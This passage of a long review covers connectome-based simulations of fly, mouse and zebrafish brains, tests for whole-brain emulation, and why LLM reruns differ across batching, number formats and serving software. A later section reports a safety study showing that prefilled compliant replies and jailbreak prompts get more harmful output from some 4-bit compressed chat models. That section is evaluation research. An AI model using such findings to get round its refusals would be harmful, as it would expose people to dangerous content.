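Shiu and colleagues took all these values from earlier work. Their one free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 mV. With these equations, it takes input from about 160 excitatory synapses at the same moment to make a resting neuron spike.

No neurons in the model fire until the user activates some. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sensory neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's feeding tube. To check that this depended on the wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar neurons firing 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in 1 run out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

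The broadest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. For each type, Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict whether activating it would make MN9 fire. They then genetically altered flies so that light would activate the same type, turned on the light, and watched the rostrum.

| | Flies extended the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
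| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95 per cent of the types. However, only 14 types made the flies extend the rostrum, so a rule that always predicted no extension would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Better evidence for the model is that it found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent if this screen is excluded.

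Some correct predictions were surprising, which makes them stronger evidence. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding, but too weakly to cancel the response to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons would cancel it, and flies behaved as predicted.

In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Despite the similar counts, the model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the effect of the second group, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

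The errors came from things the model leaves out. In living flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory cell. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons don't fire at rest, so Phantom has no activity to silence. Another type, Usnea, probably relies on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act at a distance from synapses. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

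Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. For a few kinds of taste and touch, their tests support claims about which neurons respond and which a behaviour needs, but claims about a particular neuron's firing rate would need different evidence.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten maps of its wiring. But according to Shiu and colleagues, recent experiments found that the wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads from one neuron to another, because much of the signalling happens outside synapses. Some models combine the worm's nervous system with a simulated body and surroundings, and they reproduce basic behaviours. This is a weaker test than matching the activity of its neurons, since many different networks might make a simulated worm crawl. The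 stronger test is hard to carry out because researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons individually.

### Adding a task to the wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a task to find the values missing from a connectome. Their model covers the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these cells communicate with graded signals, so the simulated neurons don't spike. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of one type share the same properties and that the wiring repeats across the eye. This left 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types.

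They then trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, adjusting the 734 numbers like the weights of any deep network. They used no recordings of neurons in the training. Because training can end in different solutions, they trained 50 networks and compared the ten best with the results of 26 published studies.

The networks predicted whether each type of neuron responds more strongly when light brightens or when it darkens. The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32 types whose preference experimenters had established, and the best single network was right for 30. The networks also reproduced the best-known fact about this circuit, that two families of cells respond to motion in particular directions, T4 to bright edges and T5 to dark ones.

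In control experiments, networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters also predicted the preferences for brighter or darker light accurately, so the score of 32 out of 32 is little evidence that training helped. These networks predicted direction preferences poorly, as did trained networks given only which types of neuron connect to which. Accurate direction predictions required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Most of the comparisons concern categories such as brighter or darker and up or down, so they don't establish how close the simulated voltages are to real ones.

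### The noise ceiling and the mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on more than 900 minutes of activity from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching natural videos. Most of the network is a core that all the mice share. Smaller parts, fitted to each mouse, correct for where its eyes pointed, account for its running and pupil size, and convert the core's output into predictions of each neuron's activity. For a new mouse, Wang and colleagues left the core unchanged and trained only the smaller parts.

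Researchers scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Even a perfect model can't reach 1, because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The highest score a model could reach given this variation is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose a neuron's activity during a video has a repeatable part, which varies over the video with variance S, and a random part with variance σ². Experimenters show the video N times and average the responses, which reduces the variance of the random part to σ²/N. A perfect model predicts the repeatable part exactly, so its correlation with the recorded average is

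CC_max = √( S / (S + σ²/N) )

If the random variance is four times S, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single showing and 0.85 for ten. Nobody can observe S directly, but it follows from two variances that can be calculated from the recordings:

S = (N × variance of the averaged response − average variance of single responses) / (N − 1)

In the example with ten showings, these variances are 1.4 and 5 times the true S, so the formula gives (14S − 5S)/9 = S.

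Wang and colleagues divide each neuron's raw correlation by its ceiling. A raw correlation of 0.6 with ten showings becomes 0.71. Squaring the result gives the share of the repeatable variance that the model explains, here about half.

For four new mice, the models with the shared core reached a median score of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings from each mouse. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The models also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from all the training data. Training on 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a median score of 0.55 on drifting striped patches. About 11 per cent of neurons clearly preferred lines at a particular angle, and for these the predicted angle typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees.

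These are strong results for neurons in living mice, but at a score of 0.65 the model explains only about 42 per cent of the repeatable variance, and half the neurons scored lower. At 0.55 it explains about 30 per cent.

A model could also score 1 relative to the ceiling without reproducing any of the variation between single responses, because averaging removes that variation. Part of what the formula treats as noise may depend on the mouse's running or alertness, so a model that receives this information could in principle score above 1.

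A model's score also depends on which neurons are included. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes recordings from 29,608 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, with 500 test images shown ten times each. The analysis kept only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably, so its scores cover about half of those recorded.

The numbers that Wang and colleagues fitted for each neuron also contained some information about its anatomy. From these numbers, a simple classifier correctly identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, and which of 11 cell types it was 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent. The core has no simulated cells or synapses, so although researchers can use it to predict the response to a new video, they can't find out what would happen if a particular synapse failed.

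### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models forecast the activity of 71,721 neurons, recorded for two hours in a single larval zebrafish. That is most of the roughly 100,000 neurons in its brain. The fish saw nine kinds of visual scene with its head fixed and its tail free to move. A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of activity (about 4 seconds or 4 minutes) and has to forecast every neuron for the next 32 steps, or about half a minute. The score is the average size of the error. No one knows the noise ceiling for this test, which is the best score a model could get given the noise in the recordings.

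Trained networks mostly did better than two simple forecasts, one that repeats the neuron's average recent activity and one that repeats its average response to the same scene earlier in the session. But when the networks received only 4 steps of activity and had to forecast 32 steps ahead, only 53 of 120 runs did better than the average response to the scene.

With 256 steps, four very different designs scored almost equally well, even though one of them forecasts each neuron from its own past alone. Neurons in a brain drive one another, so information about other neurons should help. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models don't yet use it well. They also found that the errors clustered in certain regions, especially the pallium, which probably has a role in learning and memory.

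Lueckmann and colleagues explain why the ceiling on prediction accuracy is unknown. Synapses release transmitter at random, and the fish also responds to smells, sounds and internal changes that nobody recorded. To measure the ceiling, an experimenter would have to return the whole brain to the same state many times and measure how much its later activity varied. Without that measurement, one can't tell whether the remaining error comes from flaws in the model or from this randomness and unrecorded input.

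Measuring the average error also favours cautious forecasts. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 1 in a tenth of the time steps and 0 in the rest. A forecast that is always 0 has an average error of 0.1. A simulated neuron that is active equally often, but at unrelated times, has an average error of 0.18. The constant forecast therefore scores better, even though it contains no activity and the simulated neuron is active at the right rate. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures little of the distribution of activity, and suggest adding others, such as how activity at one moment relates to later activity.

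### Different networks with the same activity

A model that matches the recordings perfectly may still work differently from the tissue. *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) gives a simple mathematical example, in which two populations of units have random connections within and between them. The modeller tries to infer the connection strengths from the power spectrum of each population's activity, which shows how strongly the activity varies at each frequency. If both populations have the same output spectrum, the strengths of the connections that population 1 receives from itself (g₁₁) and from population 2 (g₁₂) appear in the equation only as the sum g₁₁² + g₁₂², so the spectra cannot determine each strength separately.

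In the worked example, this sum is 3. Population 1 could receive all its input from itself (3 + 0), or a third from itself and the rest from population 2 (1 + 2). The spectra would be the same in both cases, but the two networks would respond differently to damage. Cutting the connections from population 2 would change nothing in the first network, but in the second it would immediately remove two-thirds of the variance in population 1's input from the network.

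Knowing the wiring reduces this ambiguity but may not remove it. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, point out that realistic models of spiking networks have too many unknowns even when they include the best available connectivity data. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 networks, for example, all had the same wiring and learned the same task, but they fell into three groups according to the behaviour of one type of neuron, T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies.

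| Response of T4c in the network | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The networks with the direction reversed did the task only about 0.4 per cent worse than the correct ones. They also used a different mechanism, in which Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c, had swapped their preferences for brighter and darker light. Networks with lower errors tended to have more realistic responses, with a correlation of 0.60, so task performance is a useful guide, but differences this small are a weak basis for choosing a mechanism.

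A single measurement was much more informative. Experiments had shown that T4c prefers upward motion, and in the networks that reproduced this preference, Mi4 and Mi9 also had the right preferences.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when wiring helps predict neural activity, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew the right answer. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between matching neurons in the two networks was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 per cent did. With more connections, the second network had more unknown strengths and so more ways to do the task. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Brains have sparse connections, which helps modellers,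 but the number of synapses between two neurons is only a partial guide to the strength of their connection.

### How many neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings are needed, in addition to the connectome, to determine a circuit's activity. They train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that stands for the real circuit. The two networks have the same connectome, but their neurons and synapses have different properties. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, the full paper, finds that the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. If the student is also trained to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it can predict the activity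 of the rest.

The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns that make it up), not on the size of the network. If 10,000 neurons follow different mixtures of five shared patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons can be enough to work out how strong each pattern is at any moment. The connectome, or wiring diagram, then helps to determine what the other neurons are doing. Without the connectome, the same recordings were not enough to infer the rest of the activity.

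A network ten times larger therefore need not require recordings from ten times as many neurons. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks had the right kind of equations and a perfect connectome. The theory worked on models of two fly circuits, but a real fly could differ from its model in ways that neither the wiring nor the fitted properties describe, such as Usnea's neuropeptides. The dimensionality may also rise when an animal behaves in more varied ways. Recordings that suffice for a fly watching moving stripes may be too few for one that is walking, feeding and fighting.

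### Whether data or hardware is the limit

Zanichelli and colleagues say that meaningful progress towards whole-brain emulation is confined to small animals, for which comprehensive datasets are becoming available. This and their figures for the mouse suggest that a lack of data limits emulation more than hardware does. A simulation of the whole mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which 25 H100 chips could hold. But the largest piece of mouse brain with a dense map of its synapses is one cubic millimetre, less than 0.25% of the whole. On the earlier estimates, memory is also a serious obstacle at human scale.

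Shiu and colleagues ran their fly network in Brian2 and traced its errors to missing biological information about inhibition and neuropeptides, which a faster computer would not supply. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their mouse model's improvement to the larger training set. The model's score fell by 2.3 per cent when they removed the part of the network that corrects for eye position, and by 2.8 per cent when they removed the part that handles running and pupil size. The choice of training objective made a larger difference, 9.6 per cent, so better methods can still help.

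The similar scores of very different networks on the zebrafish data could mean that two hours of data from one fish are too little, or that the networks are already close to the best possible score, which is unknown. The kind of data matters as much as the amount, since even ten maps of the worm's synapses can't reveal signals that travel outside synapses. Lueckmann and colleagues' fish may provide a better test because researchers are mapping the synapses of the same animal, which will make it the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain recording and a whole-brain connectome.

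On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet. The article reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility.

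Part of the difficulty is that the project's scanners will not record individual cells across the brain or show how they connect. The project will use magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygenation and flow, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of large groups of neurons. A model trained on these data might predict a person's scans very well, but many different circuits could produce the same scan, so the ambiguity would be much worse than in the fly.

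### Judging a copy by functional tests

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that someone will one day emulate a human brain and ask how to judge the result. They work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which is devoted to the idea that minds could run on something other than a brain. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's, and propose measuring it with a large set of tests.

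Some of the tests measure the network's activity, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations, synchrony, repeated spike patterns and responses to stimuli. Others measure the person's abilities, such as finding a way through a maze, remembering a sequence, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, recalling private memories or using professional skills. The emulation should match the person rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

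The tests could help modellers choose number formats and time steps. Linssen and Koene suggest running versions of a model that differ in these settings and comparing their scores. If a version that takes less computation scores the same, the other's extra precision makes no difference to what the tests measure. An emulation also needn't match a person's scores more closely than the person's own scores match from one sitting to the next. This variation sets a noise ceiling for the comparison.

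Researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or a pass mark. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". Statistics of network activity can miss the differences that matter most to an individual. For example, the correlations in the cortical microcircuit benchmark hardly depend on the strengths of individual synapses. If memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, as many neuroscientists think, an emulation could lose them and still pass a test based on these correlations. A test of particular memories would catch some of these losses, but only for the memories it covers.

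Tests of ability can also leave a model's mechanism uncertain. Some of Lappalainen and colleagues' networks had T4c cells that preferred upward motion and others had T4c cells that preferred downward motion, but almost any test of motion detection would have given both groups the same result. Researchers needed a measurement inside the fly to choose between them. Shiu and colleagues could test their model further by activating or silencing the same cells in the model and in living flies. Experimenters can't do this to thousands of cell types in a person, so they would have to judge a human emulation much more by tests that don't identify the mechanism.

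## How exactly a trained AI network can be rerun: observations of working systems

Experimenters can return a trained network on a digital chip to an earlier state and run it again, which they can't do with a living brain. Running the network is a finite calculation, so anyone who has the weights and performs the same operations in the same order gets the same result to the last bit. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, generated 100 replies from each of two small chat models, then generated them again from the same weights with greedy decoding, and every reply matched token for token.

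In everyday use, reruns often don't match, even with the same weights, prompt and decoding settings. This is usually because the chip added the same numbers in a different order.

### Why the order of additions changes

Running a language model consists mostly of computing long sums, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. To use a graphics chip (GPU) efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which changes as requests arrive and finish. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, to explain how the batch affects the order of addition. If the batch contains only this row, the program splits it between two processor cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, the program can keep both cores busy with whole rows, so it computes ((a + b) +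 c) + d.

Suppose the row is 1, 0.003, 0.003, 0.003 and the chip rounds every partial sum to BF16. The sum is 1.0078 if the row is split and 1 if it isn't, because the small numbers affect the rounded sum only if the chip adds them together first. One user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, distinguish this effect from two other sources of numerical differences. One is a change of hardware or software, which can also change the order. The other is thread timing, which matters when a GPU adds partial results in the order its parallel threads finish. They describe such additions as uncommon when a modern language model is running.

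### From a rounding error to a different text

A tiny error changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 runs on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so greedy decoding chose a different word. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a difference of 0.125 between the tokens' scores, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. The figures are therefore consistent with scores that were one rounding step apart in the first run and equal in the second.

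Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these changes in the probabilities themselves. They ran four models in BF16 on four kinds of accelerator chip, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei, with 50 runs per setting and different questions sharing the batch. Among the ten most probable tokens at each position, about 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and only about 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The variation was large only for probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

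The softmax function explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50 per cent moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99 per cent moves by only 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in all four models, and in versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion weights. They suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run by measuring how often its token probabilities fall in the middle range.

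Once one token differs, the two runs have different inputs from then on. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several at once, with the model writing 512 tokens per request each time. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After it, most pairs of texts differed again almost immediately.

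Long answers are therefore more likely to change when rerun. If rounding changes one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer changes in 39 per cent of reruns, and a 10,000-token answer almost always does. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, should be affected most.

### How much the scores change

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding. The 12 settings covered every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across these settings on two sets of mathematics problems.

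| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. A model with an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each problem would show about the same spread. With only 12 settings, the 9.15 figure is itself uncertain by about a fifth. The contrast with FP32 is still clear, because in FP32 each of the four models had the same AIME'24 accuracy in every setting.

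On MATH500, more than 90 per cent of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. Yet its BF16 accuracy varied by only about one point. The strong error was large and the weak error small, as in many of the spiking networks. Answer length was less stable. In BF16, its standard deviation between settings was about 2,800 tokens on MATH500 and 9,200 on AIME'24.

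By the worst-case bound, a 32-layer network would need about 55 binary digits to keep the final error below 0.001, so FP32, which has 24, would not be precise enough. In practice, rounding errors evidently grow far less than the bound allows.

FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication. This method, LayerCast, uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged. FP32 makes runs agree with one another, but if a company deploys a model in BF16, an FP32 copy may consistently produce different text from what users get.

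### Two accounts of the cause

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to thread scheduling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and argues that it is largely wrong. It points out that a GPU can repeat the same BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get identical bits each time, and that the operations needed to run a language model almost never add numbers in the order they arrive. The article instead attributes the differing results to changes in the number of other requests on the server, which change the batch size.

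Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but from the 103rd, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the main operations with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, where the usual program might split 1,000 values into four equal parts, the new one always uses parts of 256, leaving a last part of 232. With these versions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

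This is stronger evidence about the cause than the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which changed the batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs but did not isolate thread timing. Kaya's identical reruns also support the batch-size account, but that account is incomplete. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran models one request at a time with greedy decoding, and most programs gave the same score in all twelve runs. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, still varied by ±2.56 points. They also found a case where thread timing affected the choice of token. When two tokens had exactly equal scores, the program LMDeploy chose whichever its parallel threads delivered first.

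The evidence on batch size is mixed. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests on one GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less as batches grew from 8 to 32 on several GPUs. Batch size is probably the main reason identical requests to one server get different answers, but even with a fixed order within each batch, a change of GPU or software can still cause differences. Higher precision reduces all these differences but doesn't eliminate any of them.

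### The price of exact reruns

Batch-invariant calculation is slower because the program can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual method, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests, but only 415 when one of them required reproducible output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower method. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74 per cent.

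Both groups found faster methods that rely on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most GPU operations give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, provided the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. With this method, one step of generating text takes 32.6 ms, compared with 88.4 ms for the batch-invariant method and 19.4 ms for the usual one. Identical results are guaranteed only with the same hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs.

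Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed and then check it. Their program recalculates the latest tokens in a batch of fixed size and, if any differ, goes back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need reproducible output can skip the check.

AI tools that write GPU code could reintroduce the problem. Bao and colleagues examined 83 AI-written GPU programs for operations where batch size matters, and 19 gave results that changed with the batch. Developers usually test such programs for speed and approximate correctness, and these tests don't reveal the fault.

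### Hidden defaults and hosted models

Some differences between reruns come from software settings rather than rounding. Pape and colleagues ran five models in FP16 on the same GPU with six programs. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 78.47 per cent with the reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, and 61.87 per cent with Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. Ollama was adding an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalising repeated words. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty, in a separate test, raised it by 11.67.

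After correcting such defaults, Pape and colleagues still found smaller differences with no consistent direction. Servers often save the results for part of a prompt and reuse them, which splits the calculation differently. Turning off this reuse raised the same model's GPQA score by 3.54 points on Ollama, or 7 questions out of 198, and lowered it by 0.51 points on another program. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, differed by 8.9 points between programs.

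Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared three models on five programs and six benchmarks in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*. They found that the choice of program can significantly change a model's score under greedy decoding. The differences were larger on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of social bias.

Outsiders can control very little about how a model runs on a company's own servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned over two weeks for the one-letter prompt "x". They fluctuated between identical requests, probably in part because the requests went to different GPUs.

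Greedy decoding may not be available. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to zero. The temperature divides every token's score before the softmax step, so low values concentrate the probability on the top token. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support this setting, but that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepts it without a warning. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model.

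Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a measure of this hidden variation. A system's background temperature is the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free model would vary as much as the real system does at temperature zero. To estimate it, they asked a small local model 200 questions, 32 times each, at a range of temperatures and recorded how often the answers were identical. They then looked for the temperature at which the local model's variation best matched that of a hosted model. Because the two models differ, the comparison also reflects how often each one faces a near-tie.

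### Models compressed to 8 or 4 bits

Developers often shrink a model by rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. A common 4-bit format divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values, with the spacing chosen separately for each group. The rounding error is at most 1/30 of the group's range with 4 bits and 1/510 with 8 bits.

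Kaya compared compressed copies of three small chat models with the BF16 originals. For the forced start in the table, Kaya tested refusal by giving each model 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. Another AI model judged whether the reply went on to give harmful content. For the free start, Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. The figures are changes in the compliance rate, in percentage points.

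| Model | 8 bits, forced start | 4 bits, forced start | 4 bits, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

At 8 bits, only 7 to 35 per cent of the replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 per cent of the prompts. But the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. An 8-bit copy therefore gives a good estimate of how often the original complies, though it usually doesn't reproduce the original's exact reply to a given prompt.

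At 4 bits, two of the changes were too large to be chance. For Qwen2.5-3B, 68 prompts produced harmful content only in the compressed copy, and 33 only in the original. If the direction of each change were random, these counts would typically differ by about √(68 + 33), or 10, but they differed by 35. For Llama-3.2-3B under a free start, the corresponding counts were 13 and 54, which differ by 41 when about 8 would be typical. The compressed Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't any better at recognising harm.

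The size of the first effect is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand and estimated the increase for Qwen2.5-3B at 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The AI judge tended to miss harm in replies cut off by the 128-token limit just as they began to comply.

Kaya then tested whether any error of this size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, changed the models' behaviour by nearly zero on average. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the errors changed it roughly in proportion. Compression rounds the weights once, so the same errors affect every request and do not average out over many runs. Rounding the threshold of a spiking network causes the same problem.

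Ordinary tests of ability can miss such changes. Kaya measured the probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The 8-bit copies gave almost the same probabilities as the originals. At 4 bits, the typical probability per token fell by 13 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B but by only 4 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusals changed most. When Kaya applied only half the rounding error to the Llama model, these probabilities hardly changed, but compliance with the jailbreak prompts still fell by 5.8 points.

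The internal features involved in refusal can survive compression even when behaviour changes. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Kaya reports Chhabra and Khalili's finding that 8-bit compression and one 4-bit method left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions). Kaya found that the 4-bit rounding errors shifted both affected models' activations along this direction. They also shifted the activations of copies whose behaviour stayed the same, so the shift didn't predict whether a model would refuse more or less. Finding the same feature in a compressed copy therefore doesn't show that the copy uses it in the same way. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes comparing, layer by layer, how models recognise danger internally before and after compression.

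Kaya's study covers three small models with greedy decoding, and its results don't transfer to other 4-bit formats. The two affected models showed no shift when compressed to Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp. Kaya also cites an audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed copies, but by no more than 3 points in any Q4_K_M copy.

### Networks on analogue chips

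A network on an analogue chip has no exact list of weights to copy. In the design that Ulmann and colleagues review, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device in a grid. The inputs arrive as voltages, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. The grid therefore multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step, without moving the weights to a processor.

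The devices on an analog chip differ from one another, and setting their conductances precisely is difficult. A network trained in software therefore loses accuracy when engineers transfer it to the chip. Weights that work on one chip can't simply be copied to another, so engineers have to train or fine-tune the network on the chip that will run it. The conductances may then drift, so the network needs retraining or recalibration from time to time. Some researchers call this mortal computation, because the learned solution is lost when the hardware fails.

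Suppose 256 devices feed one wire, with inputs of equal size and weights of equal size but mixed signs. If each product has a size of 1, the total is typically about 16 in either direction. If each conductance is independently wrong by about 2 per cent, the typical error in the total is 0.32, or 2 per cent of a typical total. That is about five times the largest relative rounding error of a single BF16 operation.

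Engineers express such errors as an effective number of bits, the resolution of an ideal digital format with the same typical error. In this example it is almost 9 bits over the whole range from −256 to 256, but only about 6 over the range from −32 to 32, where nearly all the results fall. Ulmann and colleagues note that the effective number of bits of such a multiplication depends on the precision of the conductances, the resolution of the inputs and how many rows are in use at once. For chips that solve matrix equations, they consider 4- to 8-bit converters sufficient to digitize the results.

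A digital model can predict a particular chip much better than this if engineers first measure the chip's conductances, because the model can then include the 2 per cent deviations. If the measurements are accurate to 0.2 per cent, the error in the example shrinks tenfold. The remaining error comes from drift since the measurement and from random noise in each run, and the model can match only the noise's average and spread. Any stated precision for such a model must therefore name the chip and say how long after calibration it holds. A model of the general design could predict the average performance of many chips while being wrong about each one.

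Converting signals between analogue and digital form can take more energy than the analogue calculation itself, so designers would like to keep signals analogue from the first layer to the last. Engineers would have fewer intermediate readings from such a chip to check against a digital model.

### What evaluators need to record and repeat

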